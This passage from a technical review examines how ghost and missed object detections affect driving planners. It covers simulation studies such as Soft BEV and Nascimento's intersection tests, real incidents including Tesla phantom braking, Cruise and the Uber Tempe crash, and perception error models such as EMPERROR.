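The tests used the "regular traffic" setting of the NoCrash benchmark in a second town. A run fails if the car hits anything or does not reach its destination in time. The table shows the averages at a ghost probability of 10%. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes.

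| Planner | Objects in the test | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean objects | True objects | 4.2 | 2.5 | 20.5 | 0% |
| Trained on clean objects | Ghosts, scores ignored | 3.2 | 2.8 | 24.1 | 0% |
| Trained on clean objects | Ghosts, low scores removed | 4.0 | 2.5 | 20.6 | 5% |
| Trained on clean objects | Low scores removed, score distributions shifted | 3.9 | 2.5 | 21.0 | 5% |
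| Soft BEV | Ghosts | 4.2 | 2.5 | 20.4 | 5% |
| Soft BEV | Ghosts, score distributions shifted | 4.2 | 2.5 | 20.3 | 5% |

Ghost objects reduced the clean-trained planner's average speed by 24% and increased its jerk by 18%. The real slowdown was probably larger, because the average excludes speeds below 1 m/s to limit the influence of traffic lights, which also leaves out time spent stopped for a ghost.

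The absence of collisions does not show that false braking is safe. CARLA's traffic programs react without a human driver's delay, so a car that brakes for no reason is less likely to be hit there than on a real road. Slower driving may also have prevented some collisions.

Removing boxes with low scores restored most of the clean-trained planner's performance without retraining. The researchers set the threshold from the known spread of the scores ("3-sigma"), then made the test harder by randomly shifting the means of the score distributions by up to 0.2 and their standard deviations by up to 0.1 without adjusting the threshold. Even with shifted scores, the threshold recovered 0.7 of the 1.0 m/s lost to ghosts, and Soft BEV recovered the remaining 0.3. Bühler and colleagues conclude that naive thresholding is not enough, but their figures support only the more modest claim that it leaves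 part of the loss unrecovered.

Further tests varied the noise for the Soft BEV planner alone. With ghost probabilities of 5%, 10% and 50%, it completed 97.5%, 92.5% and 95% of its runs. With a 5% ghost probability and small, medium and large shifts in the scores, it completed 92.5%, 90% and 92.5%. The completion rate did not fall steadily as the noise increased in either series.

### How long the simulated ghosts lasted

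In the tests, a ghost could persist from one frame to the next with a "decaying probability". According to the paper, the decay rate is 0.8 and ghosts typically survive two to three frames.

The simplest reading of this is a constant 80% chance of surviving each frame, but that gives a mean life of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 frames. The stated two to three frames fit better if the chance itself decays, from 0.8 after the first frame to 0.64 after the second, 0.51 after the third, and so on. The probability that a ghost lasts at least *n* frames, and its mean life, are then

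$$P(N\ge n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n-1}0.8^{k}=0.8^{\,n(n-1)/2},\qquad \mathbb{E}[N]=1+0.8+0.51+0.26+0.11+\dots\approx 2.7$$

On this reading, 54% of ghosts last two or three frames and only about 4% last six or more. At ten frames a second, ghosts last 0.27 seconds on average, which is close to the second row of the braking table.

The model also makes the tests noisier than the training data. If a new ghost has a 10% chance of appearing in each frame, about 25% of frames contain at least one ghost, compared with 10% in training. If the chance is 50%, about 82% of frames do. The 95% success rate at that setting is therefore the study's best evidence that the Soft BEV planner tolerates more frequent ghosts than it saw in training.

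These ghosts were easy to recognise because they were short-lived and received a new, usually low score in every frame. A reflection or shadow that a detector repeatedly mistakes for a car, however, may keep a high score for several seconds.

### A real detector and the study's limits

The last experiment replaced the artificial noise with PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector that the researchers trained on 100,000 simulated scans. They ran it with a 32-beam and a 64-beam lidar. The Soft BEV planner, which had never trained on this detector's scores, had a collision rate of 5% with both. The clean-trained planner, which received only boxes scoring at least 0.5, had a collision rate of 10% with 32 beams and 5% with 64.

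This test used realistic errors, but it provides little evidence about ghosts. The paper reports only collision rates for the test, not speed or jerk, so it does not show whether Soft BEV reduced false braking. The detectors were also much weaker on pedestrians than on cars. Within 25 metres, their average precision was 93% to 96% for cars and 62% to 69% for pedestrians, under the most lenient matching distance. Some of the collisions may therefore have involved pedestrians the detectors missed.

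The number of runs was small. Success rates in steps of 2.5 points suggest about 40 runs per setting, so a collision rate of 5% would be two runs. If two planners were equally safe and had two collisions between them in 80 runs, both would involve the same planner about half the time. Bühler and colleagues note that the collision figures have low statistical significance. The same caution applies to the PointPillars result, where the difference between 10% and 5% would be two runs, and to the success rates, which differ by at most three runs.

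The study also changed two things at once. The Soft BEV planner had noisy objects in its training data and confidence scores in its input, while the comparison planner had neither. Testing a third planner, trained on the same noisy objects but without scores, would have shown how much each change contributed. The complete method still clearly restored speed and smoothness.

The noise model added ghosts but never removed a real object, because the researchers assumed a detector tuned to miss almost nothing, even if that meant more ghosts. Under this noise model, a planner that learns to ignore faint boxes incurs almost no penalty. With a real detector, some faint boxes are pedestrians in poor light, and the experiment does not measure how often the Soft BEV planner would have driven at them.

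### Phantom obstacles in front of a real car

In later tests on a real vehicle, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025, *Seeing is Deceiving*) created phantom obstacles in the lidar data of a Kia Soul. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system whose planner is hand-written rather than learned. It drove itself at 8 km/h on a closed site, with a safety driver on board.

In every successful trial, the planner started its procedure for stopping at an obstacle, though the phantom appeared at different moments. In one arrangement, it appeared only a few metres away when the car had almost completed a turn, and the car halted abruptly. In another, the car began to brake early in the turn and stopped partway through it. In a third, the car stopped well before the turn, on an open road. The trials do not give a failure rate because the researchers produced the phantoms on purpose and describe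 the response only for the trials that worked.

Autoware treated even a phantom with the label "unknown" and a low score as an obstacle, so the car could stop without a confident detection. Other phantoms received the label "car" with a confidence of 65% or 74%. In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of the same kind of phantom. The highest phantom score was 0.705, while the median score of the real objects was 0.70. Soft BEV would offer little protection against a ghost that scores this high, because it relies on ghosts scoring lower than real objects.

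Both groups used simulation to study the risk of a rear-end collision. Yahia and colleagues used a hand-written driving agent supplied with CARLA. When a phantom object appeared, the car braked from over 25 km/h to a stop in about one second, and the car behind hit it in all three configurations they list.

Bouferroum and colleagues connected Autoware itself to CARLA. The car stopped in all 20 runs with a phantom object and in none of the 20 runs with the reflection that caused it switched off. Half of the stops lasted less than 0.88 seconds, and none lasted two seconds. In five further runs, they added a following car that reacted to braking after 1.75 seconds, and it hit the stopped car every time. These runs repeated one low-speed turn with small differences in software timing, so they show that a stop of about a second can be long enough to cause a crash, but not how likely such a crash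 is in ordinary traffic.

The recordings from these runs also show why the car set off again. The detector labelled the ghost as a car, and the tracker rated its existence as almost certain. As the real car approached, the visible part of the ghost shrank and the detector's score for it fell below 0.35. The tracker then deleted the ghost and the car moved off, although the lidar was still returning between 104 and 278 false points per scan. How long the ghost stayed on the object list therefore depended on the detector's scoring and the tracker's rules as well as on the sensor data.

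Autoware is programmed to stop for any obstacle in its path, whereas an imitation-learned planner given the same boxes might slow down, steer around the phantom obstacle or drive on, depending on which training scenes the situation most resembles.

### Phantom braking in Tesla cars

The largest public record of false braking on real roads concerns Tesla. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. The opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), reports 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 affected cars. The investigation covered braking while adaptive cruise control was active, including under Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, but not automatic emergency braking, a separate function that also works when a person is driving.

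NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 25,900 unique incidents, most of them from Tesla's own records, and no crashes or injuries. Drivers typically complained that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. They usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

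These figures are consistent with the absence of crashes. A car that loses 15 mph over two seconds brakes at about 3.4 m/s² and falls back roughly 7 metres in that time, while a two-second following gap at 65 mph is 58 metres. But the gap keeps closing until the car regains its speed, so the braking remained harmless partly because drivers pressed the accelerator, and a car without an attentive driver would have to recover by itself.

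NHTSA says it closed the case partly because of a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but that the closure is not a finding that no safety defect exists. Reports had also become rare, with 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Complaint numbers are an imperfect measure of how often the cars braked falsely, because they rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage.

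The closing document does not name a cause, but several details point towards perception. Many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road, and some of the patterns in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected braking. Tesla's explanation is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its final response confidential permanently.

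NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, for a related Tesla recall, describes a perception fault in which a communication failure could make the neural networks processing video on one chip run inconsistently. The networks could then output negative velocities when other vehicles were present, which could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking. The fault was therefore in the estimated speed rather than an invented object, and it affected emergency braking, which the later investigation excluded.

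The planner behind most of the complaints was probably hand-written. A single neural network replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for city driving, according to a Tesla release note quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, dates the equivalent change for highway driving to the end of September 2024, more than two years after the investigation opened. Both articles concern Full Self-Driving, not the simpler cruise control and Autopilot systems that the investigation also covered. The Tesla record shows that false braking occurs in production cars, but it is not evidence about how imitation-learned planners handle ghost objects.

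### Robotaxi crashes after hard braking

NHTSA's investigations of two robotaxi companies found crashes. The Washington Times (2024) reports that investigators identified 10 collisions among 7,632 incidents involving Cruise, or about one in 760. Some of the hard stops in that total may have been justified.

GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* (2024) quotes three possible causes of the hard braking from Cruise's recall. The software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle following closely, the car's sensors could lose precision because that vehicle was so near, or the software could respond wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. Only the last could include a ghost in the car's path. The software update improved perception, prediction and planning together, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise autonomous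 vehicles after recall*, so the later drop in hard braking does not show which of them had been responsible.

Hard braking by Zoox robotaxis contributed to four collisions, three of which involved injuries. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) states that each collision involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes motorcyclists and cyclists. In one case, the road user approached quickly from behind and crossed from the left to the right side of the lane, and the software wrongly predicted a collision. The false braking in that case came from a wrong prediction about a real road user, not from a ghost object.

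## Missed objects and late reactions

A false detection gives an object-based planner a box, usually with a confidence score, that the planner can learn to discount. A missed object adds nothing to the input, so even a planner that copies its expert perfectly drives as if the object were not there. Bühler and colleagues call misses "irrecoverable" for planners that depend on a separate perception system.

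Weighing the consequences doesn't solve the problem either. The rule in the doubtful-box example stops the car once the probability of an obstacle exceeds about 1%, but far fewer than 1% of empty-looking lanes contain a stopped car, so the rule wouldn't stop the car. The remaining clues are indirect, such as other cars braking or steering around something. A learned planner might react to these if the experts in its training data did.

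### Permanent misses, dropouts, late detections and blind zones

The effect of a miss depends on when the object is absent from the list. In a permanent miss, the detector never reports the object, perhaps because it looks like nothing in the training data, and the car approaches without slowing. In a brief dropout, the object disappears from the list and returns, so a car that was braking may release the brake or accelerate.

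When an object is first detected late, the planner has the right information but less distance in which to react. Distance from the object is a common cause of late detection. For the lidar detectors that Bühler and colleagues trained, average precision for pedestrians fell by more than a third, to between 29% and 45%, when they included pedestrians within 50 metres instead of 25.

In a systematic blind zone, several cars can vanish together, which also removes the indirect clues that their behaviour would have given.

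### What half a second costs

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with an obstacle 20 metres ahead, and it can brake at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, or 16.1 metres, so it stops with 3.9 metres to spare if it brakes at once. If braking starts after a delay τ, the car first covers *v*τ at full speed. When the remaining distance is too short, it hits the obstacle at

$$v_{\text{hit}}=\sqrt{v^2-2a\,(d-v\tau)}$$

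where *d* is the distance at which braking should have started.

| Delay | Distance left when braking starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20.0 m | Stops with 3.9 m to spare |
| 0.28 s | 16.1 m | Stops just short of the obstacle |
| 0.4 s | 14.4 m | Hits it at 4.4 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 13.1 m | Hits it at 6.0 m/s |
| 0.75 s | 9.6 m | Hits it at 8.8 m/s |
| 1 s | 6.1 m | Hits it at 10.9 m/s |

The car can still stop safely if it brakes up to 0.28 seconds late, but a 0.5-second delay leads to a collision at 6 m/s. The harm from a ghost grows gradually with its duration, whereas a miss does no harm until the delay exceeds the safety margin, after which the impact speed rises steeply. With the obstacle 40 metres ahead, the same car could start braking 1.7 seconds late and still stop in time.

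Losing a detection during braking can be as bad as starting to brake late. If the car in the example brakes immediately, loses the obstacle after half a second and holds its speed for the next half-second, it hits the obstacle at 4.3 m/s. If it instead accelerates at 1.6 m/s² during that half-second because the road looks clear, it hits at 6.2 m/s, slightly faster than if it had braked half a second late but detected the obstacle throughout.

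### How trackers bridge gaps and add delay

If detections of a known object stop briefly, a tracker can keep the object in the planner's input. While no detection matches the object, the tracker predicts its position with a motion model, increases its uncertainty and lowers its survival score. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this coasting and recommends deleting the object after a set number of seconds or frames without a match.

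Coasting keeps the object on the list but cannot detect changes in its motion during the gap. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² throughout a half-second dropout, a tracker that assumes constant speed places it 0.75 metres too far forward and overestimates its speed by 3 m/s by the end.

*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception systems, gives the example of a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the car after nine consecutive missed frames, and after fourteen the interruption to braking is long enough to be hazardous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reuses this pattern but counts a miss as hazardous only inside a region of interest.

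The probability of fourteen consecutive misses depends on their cause. If a detector independently misses a car in 10% of frames, the chance that it misses the car in fourteen given frames is 10⁻¹⁴. But if the detector never recognises 10% of cars because of their shape or surface, the chance is 10% however many frames there are. *The missing link* makes a similar distinction for position errors, between rain, which may disturb each frame separately, and a reflective car body, which causes the same error every time. Coasting therefore works well against random dropouts but does little against persistent ones.

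Waiting for several detections before confirming an object keeps brief false detections off the object list, but it also delays real objects. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) requires five detections and a track age of at least half a second. It is mainly for roadside cameras, where the delay does little harm. In the braking example, the same half-second delay would cause the collision at 6 m/s.

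The delay is longest for objects that are hard to see. If the detector finds an object in each frame with independent probability *p*, the average number of frames until it has found the object *k* times in a row is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{frames}]=\frac{1-p^k}{(1-p)\,p^k}$$

Reporting the object at its first detection takes 1/*p* frames on average. Subtracting this from the average time to confirm the object gives the delay that confirmation adds, shown here for a rule that requires three detections in a row at ten frames a second.

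| Share of frames in which the detector finds the object | Average added delay | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.26 s | 3.6 m |
| 70% | 0.50 s | 6.9 m |
| 50% | 1.2 s | 16.7 m |

The rule is very effective against random false detections. A false box that appears at one spot in 5% of frames has a one in 8,000 chance of appearing in three given frames. But if the detector finds a pedestrian in poor light in only half the frames, the rule delays the planner's response by more than a second. Accepting any object detected in three out of five consecutive frames would shorten that delay but let more false detections through.

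The score at which a tracker starts following an object involves the same trade-off. *OmniTrack++* (2025) found that a low threshold adds noisy, short-lived tracks and a high one misses objects early in their motion. A threshold of around 0.5 gave the best results on a measure of tracking accuracy, but that measure does not account for how close the car is to the object.

### Dropouts in rule-based safety controllers

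*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested how detection errors affect a car in closed-loop simulation. The car used two controllers, both rule-based rather than imitation-learned. Adaptive cruise control kept a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the vehicle ahead, and automatic emergency braking acted when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. The researchers changed the detector's output directly to imitate the errors an attacker could cause by placing objects near the road.

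The researchers report that, without these errors, the car had no collisions in highway following, stop-and-go traffic, cut-ins or encounters with parked vehicles. On the highway, when the vehicle ahead disappeared from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. Emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the minimum time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard estimate.

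If the vehicle ahead holds its speed and the car brakes at 6 m/s², braking that starts 1.2 seconds before a collision would otherwise occur can remove a speed difference of up to 14.4 m/s. A 0.6-second delay halves this to 7.2 m/s.

Collisions were rarer in stop-and-go traffic, but the car came within a metre of another vehicle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without detection errors. On the highway, the car also braked half a second late when the detector overestimated distances by 20%. Detections that alternated between frames made the car brake and accelerate repeatedly in 52.4% of runs.

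Ganiuly and colleagues also tried simple safeguards. Requiring an obstacle to persist for three frames before emergency braking cut false emergency stops by 63.7%, but they do not report how much this rule alone delayed braking for real obstacles. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced the highway collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% and increased travel time by 6.8%.

The exact percentages may be unreliable because the paper's baseline figures conflict. It gives 6.0 m/s² as the highest deceleration during emergency braking without errors, but elsewhere reports values above 6.5 m/s² in 4.8% of baseline cases. The mechanism is more convincing than the percentages, and it could affect learned planners that use object histories. If the tracker gives a new identity to a car that reappears, the planner receives an object with no history, which may be rare in clean training data.

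### A learned planner with a shorter view

Bühler and colleagues tested how an imitation-learned planner handles missing information by cutting its bird's-eye view down to a circle around the car. With a radius of 18 metres, the planner still completed 97.5% of its runs, matching the best result in the other tests. With 12 metres it completed 57.5%, and with a half-circle of 6 metres it completed none.

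At an estimated 40 runs per setting, the drop from 18 to 12 metres added about 16 failures, far too many to be chance. Late braking probably explains only part of this increase. The car averaged about 4 m/s in the other tests, and braking at 6 m/s² it could stop from that speed in less than 1.5 metres, or from 8 m/s in 5.3 metres.

The smaller view may have hidden parts of the road as well as other vehicles, and some runs may have failed by running out of time rather than colliding. The test therefore shows that this planner needed more than 12 metres of view to drive normally, but it does not show how often the planner would hit an object that appeared late. The 6-metre result is even harder to interpret because the researchers changed both the shape and the size of the view.

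### Missed cars at a simulated intersection

Nascimento and colleagues compared misses with other errors in the same traffic scene. Their simulated car used a hand-written controller to find a safe gap and cross a road where five other cars had priority. They completed 8,695 baseline runs, which included ordinary sensor noise, and 9,661 runs with an added error. About 1% of the baseline runs ended in a collision. At rates this low, an odds ratio of 5 means roughly five times the risk.

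| Added error | Odds of a collision relative to baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed car | 5.20 | 3.91 to 6.88 |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69 to 6.54 |
| Rotated positions | 2.52 | 1.94 to 3.27 |
| Phantom car | 2.23 | 1.53 to 3.17 |
| Delay | 1.81 | 1.11 to 2.81 |
| Scaled distances | 1.46 | 0.68 to 2.74 |

The average for delay combines a delay of 0.29 seconds, which did not significantly change the odds of a collision, with one of 0.58 seconds, which tripled them. This fits the braking example, where a delay does no harm until it exceeds the available margin.

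The timing of the traffic also mattered. The odds of a collision were about six times the baseline when a miss or a phantom was applied to the first car in the crossing stream, and a quarter of the baseline when it was applied to the third. These figures combine misses and phantoms, so they do not show how much each contributed. Nascimento and colleagues attribute the pattern to the particular speeds and starting positions in their scene.

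They also measured the minimum distance to another car, where misses ranked only fifth out of six. That ranking is unreliable. For permanent errors, the software randomly set once per run whether the error would occur, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. On average, only 18% of those runs should have contained an error, yet the minimum distance across all of them was 1.73 metres shorter than in the baseline.

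If the errors alone had caused this, the affected runs would have come 9.5 metres closer on average, which is more than the entire baseline distance of 8.62 metres. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision odds show no such offset. They were no higher than the baseline at error probabilities of 1% and 5%, and rose to 8.5 times the baseline at 50%.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

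On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The hand-written software combined detections with programmed rules for prediction and braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed its behaviour in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

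| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
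| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her in good time, but whenever the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. As a result, it never identified her as walking across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s², the software's limit, would have stopped it in about 29 metres.

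When the software finally detected the danger, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over. Afterwards, the software would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

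Besides the pause, the software limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so braking needed 1.4 seconds to reach its full strength of 7 m/s². At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 19.3 m/s. Braking at full strength from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 8 m/s (17 mph). With the limit, removing the pause would have cut it only to about 16 m/s (35 mph), and the time lost to the changing classifications mattered more.

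The car's factory emergency braking system was switched off while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking could only make a collision less severe. An imitation-learned planner would also struggle to predict a crossing pedestrian's path if the system discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, though the crash does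 not show how such a planner would have handled the same detections.

### Are misses worse than ghosts?

Missed objects caused more collisions than false detections in the experiments that compared them. At the simulated intersection, the odds of a collision were more than twice as high with missed cars as with phantom cars, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. In Ganiuly and colleagues' study, dropouts led to crashes on the highway, whereas phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, with no reported collisions.

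Both comparisons used hand-written controllers, and the second may understate the danger of false detections. It reports no collisions "with phantom obstacles", but the danger is being hit by the vehicle behind. It does not report rear-end crashes separately, though the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds in 38.7% of the runs with false braking. The earlier simulations with a following car show that a phantom can cause a crash when the driver behind reacts too slowly.

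*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of a detection error. In one nuScenes recording, the detector missed the vehicle ahead for 38 frames. Avoiding that vehicle by braking alone would have required a deceleration of 10 m/s², the highest value on the scale, but a gentle lane change with about 0.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration would have been enough.

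A ghost detection in the same recording would have required braking at only 1.46 m/s², but it lasted 24 frames, or 12 seconds at the dataset's two labelled frames per second. Braking for that long would reduce speed by 17.5 m/s. These figures are calculated from recorded data, so they do not show what a planner would have done. The lane change also helps only if something prompts the planner to make it.

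Misses can be more severe per event and still do less harm overall if they are rare enough. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) found that the reliability of the driving policy affected safety far more than overlooked or late-detected hazards did. That result depends on the model's assumption that perception failures are rare, so misses would matter more with a less reliable detector.

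Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The records do not show how many of these followed false braking, and cars driven by people are hit from behind too. About one in 760 of Cruise's hard-braking incidents led to a crash. If false hard stops led to crashes at that rate, false detections would cause as many crashes as missed detections once there were about 760 false hard stops for every crash caused by a miss, although the crashes might not be equally severe.

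The danger of missed and false detections depends on the traffic setting. Higher speed makes a late reaction more dangerous because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, which is consistent with the higher collision rate on the highway than in stop-and-go traffic. A vehicle following closely makes false braking more dangerous but has little effect on whether the car hits an obstacle it failed to detect. At 20 km/h on a residential street with no other traffic, a false detection lasting two seconds may only delay the car, but the car would reach an undetected child ten metres ahead in less than two seconds.

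## Simulating detection errors and searching for dangerous ones

Most of the experiments above used errors researchers designed by hand, such as the ghosts in the Soft BEV tests that lasted two or three frames. To test a planner with a particular detector, engineers need errors like the ones that detector makes. They could run the detector inside a simulator, but a detector trained on real images makes different mistakes on rendered ones, and realistic video takes time to generate. When Zhu and colleagues generated camera video for planner training, one simulated run of a few seconds took 17 seconds, mostly to generate the video.

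A perception error model avoids both problems. It takes the true objects, from a simulator or from human labels, and outputs boxes that the detector might have reported in their place.

### Why independent noise is too easy a test

The simplest error model shifts every box by a random amount and deletes some boxes at random, independently for each box in each frame. These errors largely cancel out over time, whereas real detection errors often persist.

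Independent misses almost never produce a gap as long as the fourteen missed frames in the earlier example, but long gaps become much more likely if a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely. Suppose a detector finds a certain car in 90% of frames, and the probability of a miss is 0.9 after a miss but 0.011 after a detection. The chance that the detector misses the car in all ten of a given set of consecutive frames is then 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%, compared with one in 10 billion if misses are independent.

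Error persistence also affected collisions in the intersection experiment by Nascimento and colleagues, which used a hand-written controller. On average, intermittent errors affected about 18% of cycles, while permanent errors lasted from start to finish in about 18% of runs. Intermittent errors raised the odds of a collision to 2.34 times the baseline, and permanent errors raised them to 3.86 times. If the error-free runs in the permanent-error condition were as safe as the baseline, the runs with an error had roughly 16 times the baseline risk.

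Position errors work the same way. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) studied simulated robot arms that had learned by imitation to pick up and place objects. When the measured position of an object jittered independently from one reading to the next, the arms averaged out the jitter over several readings. They could not average out a constant offset of 10 millimetres, because it looks exactly like an object in a different place until the gripper touches the object. All 15 noise-trained policies that passed the study's checks reacted more strongly to the constant offset than an open-loop test had suggested, and 8 of them followed it fully. A comparable error in driving would be a detector placing a parked van half a metre too far into the lane in every frame.

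Errors also depend on the scene. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) lists four influences: where the object is relative to the car, what the object is like, how much of it other objects hide, and what happened in earlier frames. For example, large vehicles are easier to detect than small ones, and lidar works less well on dark surfaces. Errors can also occur in groups. Hanselmann and colleagues show a parking area where simple noise, unlike the real detector, gives each car an unrelated heading error.

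### Models that treat each object separately

Piazzoni and colleagues built a model of perception errors that accounts for position, occlusion and time. They ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on the recorded sensor data of nuScenes and compared its output with the human labels. They divided the area around the car into cells, using 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, and distinguished four levels of visibility within each cell. Each combination of cell and visibility level has its own probabilities of losing a detected object and of finding an undetected one, plus an average and a spread for errors in distance and direction. Where a cell contains little data, the model also uses data from neighbouring cells.

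They fitted separate versions to camera data, lidar data, and data from all sensors combined, and connected each to Apollo's hand-written planner in a closed-loop simulator. The car came within one metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs with the camera version and in none with the other two. The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, so comparing detection rates would not have revealed the problem. Its position errors were so large that the planner did not identify the collision course.

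An earlier paper by the same group, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), used hand-crafted error models. The fitted model is more realistic, but its position errors are independent from frame to frame apart from each cell's average bias, and an error on one car does not affect the errors on the car beside it. It also starts from the list of real objects, so it cannot produce false detections.

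Other models replace the grid with a small neural network that takes the properties of one object and outputs the probability that the detector finds it. The attack and sampling studies described below both use such a network and leave out false detections. Pham and Ho's open-loop comparison of image resolutions shows how much this omission matters. The choice of resolution changed the safety score of the hand-written planner PDM-Closed in 45 recorded situations, but in only 6 after they removed the false detections.

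### How EMPERROR generates a whole scene

EMPERROR, the error model by Hanselmann and colleagues, generates all the boxes in a scene together, including ghosts. It is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce many different outputs for the same input. Its input is the true scene *S* and the map *M*, and its outputs vary with a set of hidden numbers *Z* that describe an error pattern.

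The training data consists of true scenes paired with a detector's output. The researchers trained each detector on one part of nuScenes and ran it on another, because a detector makes unusually few errors on scenes it was trained on.

EMPERROR starts with a list of candidate boxes, called queries. Some begin as copies of the true objects. The network can shift or resize these copies, or give one a score near zero so that the object counts as missed. Another 128 queries match no true object and can become ghosts or duplicates. The network then compares all queries with each other and with the map, so it can learn that a truck hides the car behind it, or that a camera-based detector tends to report the same car at several distances.

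During training, one part of the network, the posterior encoder, receives the true scene together with the detector's output and compresses the error pattern into 32 numbers per query. A decoder uses these numbers to reconstruct the detector's boxes. A second encoder, the prior encoder, receives only the true scene and the map, and learns to predict which values the 32 numbers are likely to take. For each query *n* it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so after training the model can generate errors without the detector:

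$$z_n\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_n,\sigma_n^2),\qquad \tilde{B}=f(Z,S,M)$$

Here *f* is the decoder and *B̃* is the generated list of boxes. Setting every *z* to its mean gives the most typical output for the scene, and other values give less common errors. The model processes about 190 scenes a second on an older graphics card.

### How closely it matches three detectors

Hanselmann and colleagues fitted EMPERROR to three camera-based detectors: DETR3D, which uses images from a single moment, and BEVFormer and StreamPETR, which also use earlier frames. They plotted precision and average box errors against recall for both the detector and the error model, then measured the area between each pair of curves, where zero would mean a perfect match.

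| Detector | Error model | Precision | Position | Heading | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Fixed noise and random drops | 0.082 | 0.479 | 0.453 | 0.601 |
| DETR3D | Best per-object network | 0.052 | 0.116 | 0.059 | 0.204 |
| DETR3D | EMPERROR | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.133 |
| BEVFormer | Best per-object network | 0.068 | 0.142 | 0.061 | 0.145 |
| BEVFormer | EMPERROR | 0.046 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.044 |
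| StreamPETR | Best per-object network | 0.066 | 0.122 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| StreamPETR | EMPERROR | 0.056 | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.046 |

The rows for per-object networks show the best value in each column, so one row may combine results from different networks. Even against these best values, EMPERROR is closer to all three detectors in precision, position and velocity, but it has no advantage in heading.

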